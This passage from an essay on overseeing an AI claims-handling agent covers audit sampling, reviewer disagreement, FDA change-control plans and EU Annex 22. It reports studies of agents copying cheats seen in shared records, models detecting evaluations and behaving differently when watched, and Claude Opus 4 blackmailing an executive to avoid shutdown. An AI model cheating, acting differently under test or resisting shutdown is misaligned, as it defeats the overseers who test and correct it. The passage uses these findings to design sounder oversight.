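Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the warning came afterwards. The insurer should probably delete a bad settlement from the shared file instead of just marking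 it as wrong, although Vaid has not tested whether deletion works.

### When the agent changes, or seems to

These experiments also undermine the assumption that a system will behave the same way if its model and instructions have not changed. The agents that cheated had the same model and instructions as those that did not, and only the shared record differed. A firm that placed its model and instructions under change control would have logged no change. An auditor who relied on that, as AS 2201 permits for ordinary programs, would have carried forward a test result that no longer held. An organisation that uses teams of agents needs to test the team and treat shared memory as part of the system.

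Updates can also change a model's behavior substantially. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version, though customers used both under the same name. Those versions are now outdated, but the study is still a good reason to rerun a fixed set of cases after every update.

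An agent may also behave differently because it believes it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats.

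Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence that models covertly break rules less often when they are aware of a test.

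These studies use extreme scenarios and do not show that an agent would settle small claims differently during a test. They still give the insurer a reason to trust a sample of live claims more than a test before launch. If reviewers draw the sample after the agent has settled the claims, the agent cannot take more care with the ones they will review.

### Whether reviewers agree

Reviewers may miss errors in a sample they judge clean. If they recognise a share s of the errors they see, the upper limit on the error rate becomes roughly 1% divided by s. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of silent defects. Reviewers who did no better could rule out only error rates above about 2.5%, or errors on 250 claims a day. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the limit would be about 7%. Reviewers with ten minutes per claim should do better, and the insurer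 can measure their catch rate by adding claims with known errors to the sample.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its professionals. Two claims adjusters valuing the same claim typically differed by 43% of the average of their figures. If that average was $1,000, one might say $785 and the other $1,215. For underwriters, who set the price of a policy, the typical difference was 55%. Executives usually expect a difference of about 10%.

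Some decisions about people's lives vary even more. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum rulings by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

People are not always consistent either. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) asked seven software professionals to estimate how long 60 tasks would take, and included six of the tasks twice. The two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

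Human consistency is therefore a low standard, and an agent that decides one claim in 20 differently on a repeat run might easily exceed it. But the studies tested people and agents on different tasks and in different ways, so they don't show which are more consistent. The insurer could find out for its own work by giving the same few hundred claims to both the agent and the claims staff several times. It should also have two reviewers decide part of every sample without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree about 5% of the claims, they can't credibly report that the agent's error rate is below 1%.

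### Authorising updates in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for a device whose AI model improves every few months, so the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists certain future changes for the agency to authorise along with the device. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a later change consistent with an approved plan does not need a supplemental application.

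In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks makers to describe each planned change, how they will develop, test and introduce it, and what effect it could have. Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays and wants to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. Its plan would specify the test images and the share of fractures that each new version must find. If a version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again.

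Releasing a version that had failed would deviate from the plan. In the 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA warned that a deviation would generally make the device illegal to sell. Plans may cover changes the software makes to itself automatically, but a company will usually need new permission to alter the plan. Regulators from several countries adopted similar principles in August 2026. According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the principles would keep planned changes within the device's original purpose.

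Few companies use these plans so far. Only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The study's researchers could not identify what was holding companies back.

The insurer could use the same method voluntarily. Before launch, it would write down which updates it expects, which past claims it will use to test each new version, and how many errors it will accept, both overall and for groups such as customers who write in poor English. Setting the pass mark early prevents a manager from lowering it when a cheaper model narrowly fails. However, unlike a device maker, an insurer that rents its model doesn't know what each update changes, so it can plan the test but not describe the change.

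### Requiring identical outputs

European drug regulators have proposed a stricter approach for factories. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates, published for consultation *Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines. Under the draft, manufacturers should use AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model does not learn during use and always gives the same output for the same input. The draft expressly rules out large language models for these applications, but allows them for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

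Identical outputs make an inspector's job easier. If a model rejected a vial in March, the inspector can run the same image through it in June and see the same rejection. But the requirement guarantees only that the same input produces the same output. A model could still consistently accept a vial under one lamp and reject it under a slightly brighter one. The draft addresses this separately by asking manufacturers to test every relevant subgroup with enough cases for statistical confidence, watch for changes in the inputs and put the whole process under change control. A model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer would have to measure how well its human inspectors perform.

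PIC/S says it excludes language models because their outputs vary, but He's experiment shows that a supplier can make a model's outputs identical for the same input. Such a model would still be very hard to test, because nobody can list all the texts it might receive. That difficulty seems a better reason for caution than variable outputs.

The regulators are reconsidering the exclusion. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) notes of a February meeting (2026). For a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate models whose outputs vary, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical limits and human oversight would be enough (*Good manufacturing practice*). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date. On 4 November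 the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, so the rule on identical outputs is not yet in force and may never take effect in its present form.

### The same mistake every time

A consistent agent repeats its errors, but the repetition also makes them easier to find. A consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company that used AI to rate how serious its production incidents were. The quality team approved each rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review of several months of ratings then found that one site's incidents never scored above medium. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to incidents described without words such as "sterile", including some that were high-risk.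 An inconsistent model might have rated some of the packaging site's incidents correctly, which would have made the pattern harder to see.

The same could happen to the insurer if its agent wrongly refused every claim with a handwritten receipt. Suppose these make up 1% of claims, or 100 a day. A random sample of 300 claims would contain about three, and reviewers who noticed that they shared this unusual feature would suspect a common cause. The insurer could then correct the agent once, search its records for similar refusals and pay every customer affected. If 42 employees made 100 unrelated mistakes a day, the sample would also contain about three, but correcting them would help only those customers.

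But the consistent agent refuses every one of these customers until somebody checks. A customer who resubmits her claim gets the same answer, whereas with human staff she might reach someone more sensible. Robodebt did so much damage because a single averaging error recurred in hundreds of thousands of cases. A person, or at least a differently built system, should therefore handle appeals against an agent's decisions.

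The insurer can run each claim through the agent three times and send it to a person whenever the answers differ. This would catch many of the errors that the agent makes only some of the time, but none of the refusals over handwritten receipts, because all three runs would agree.
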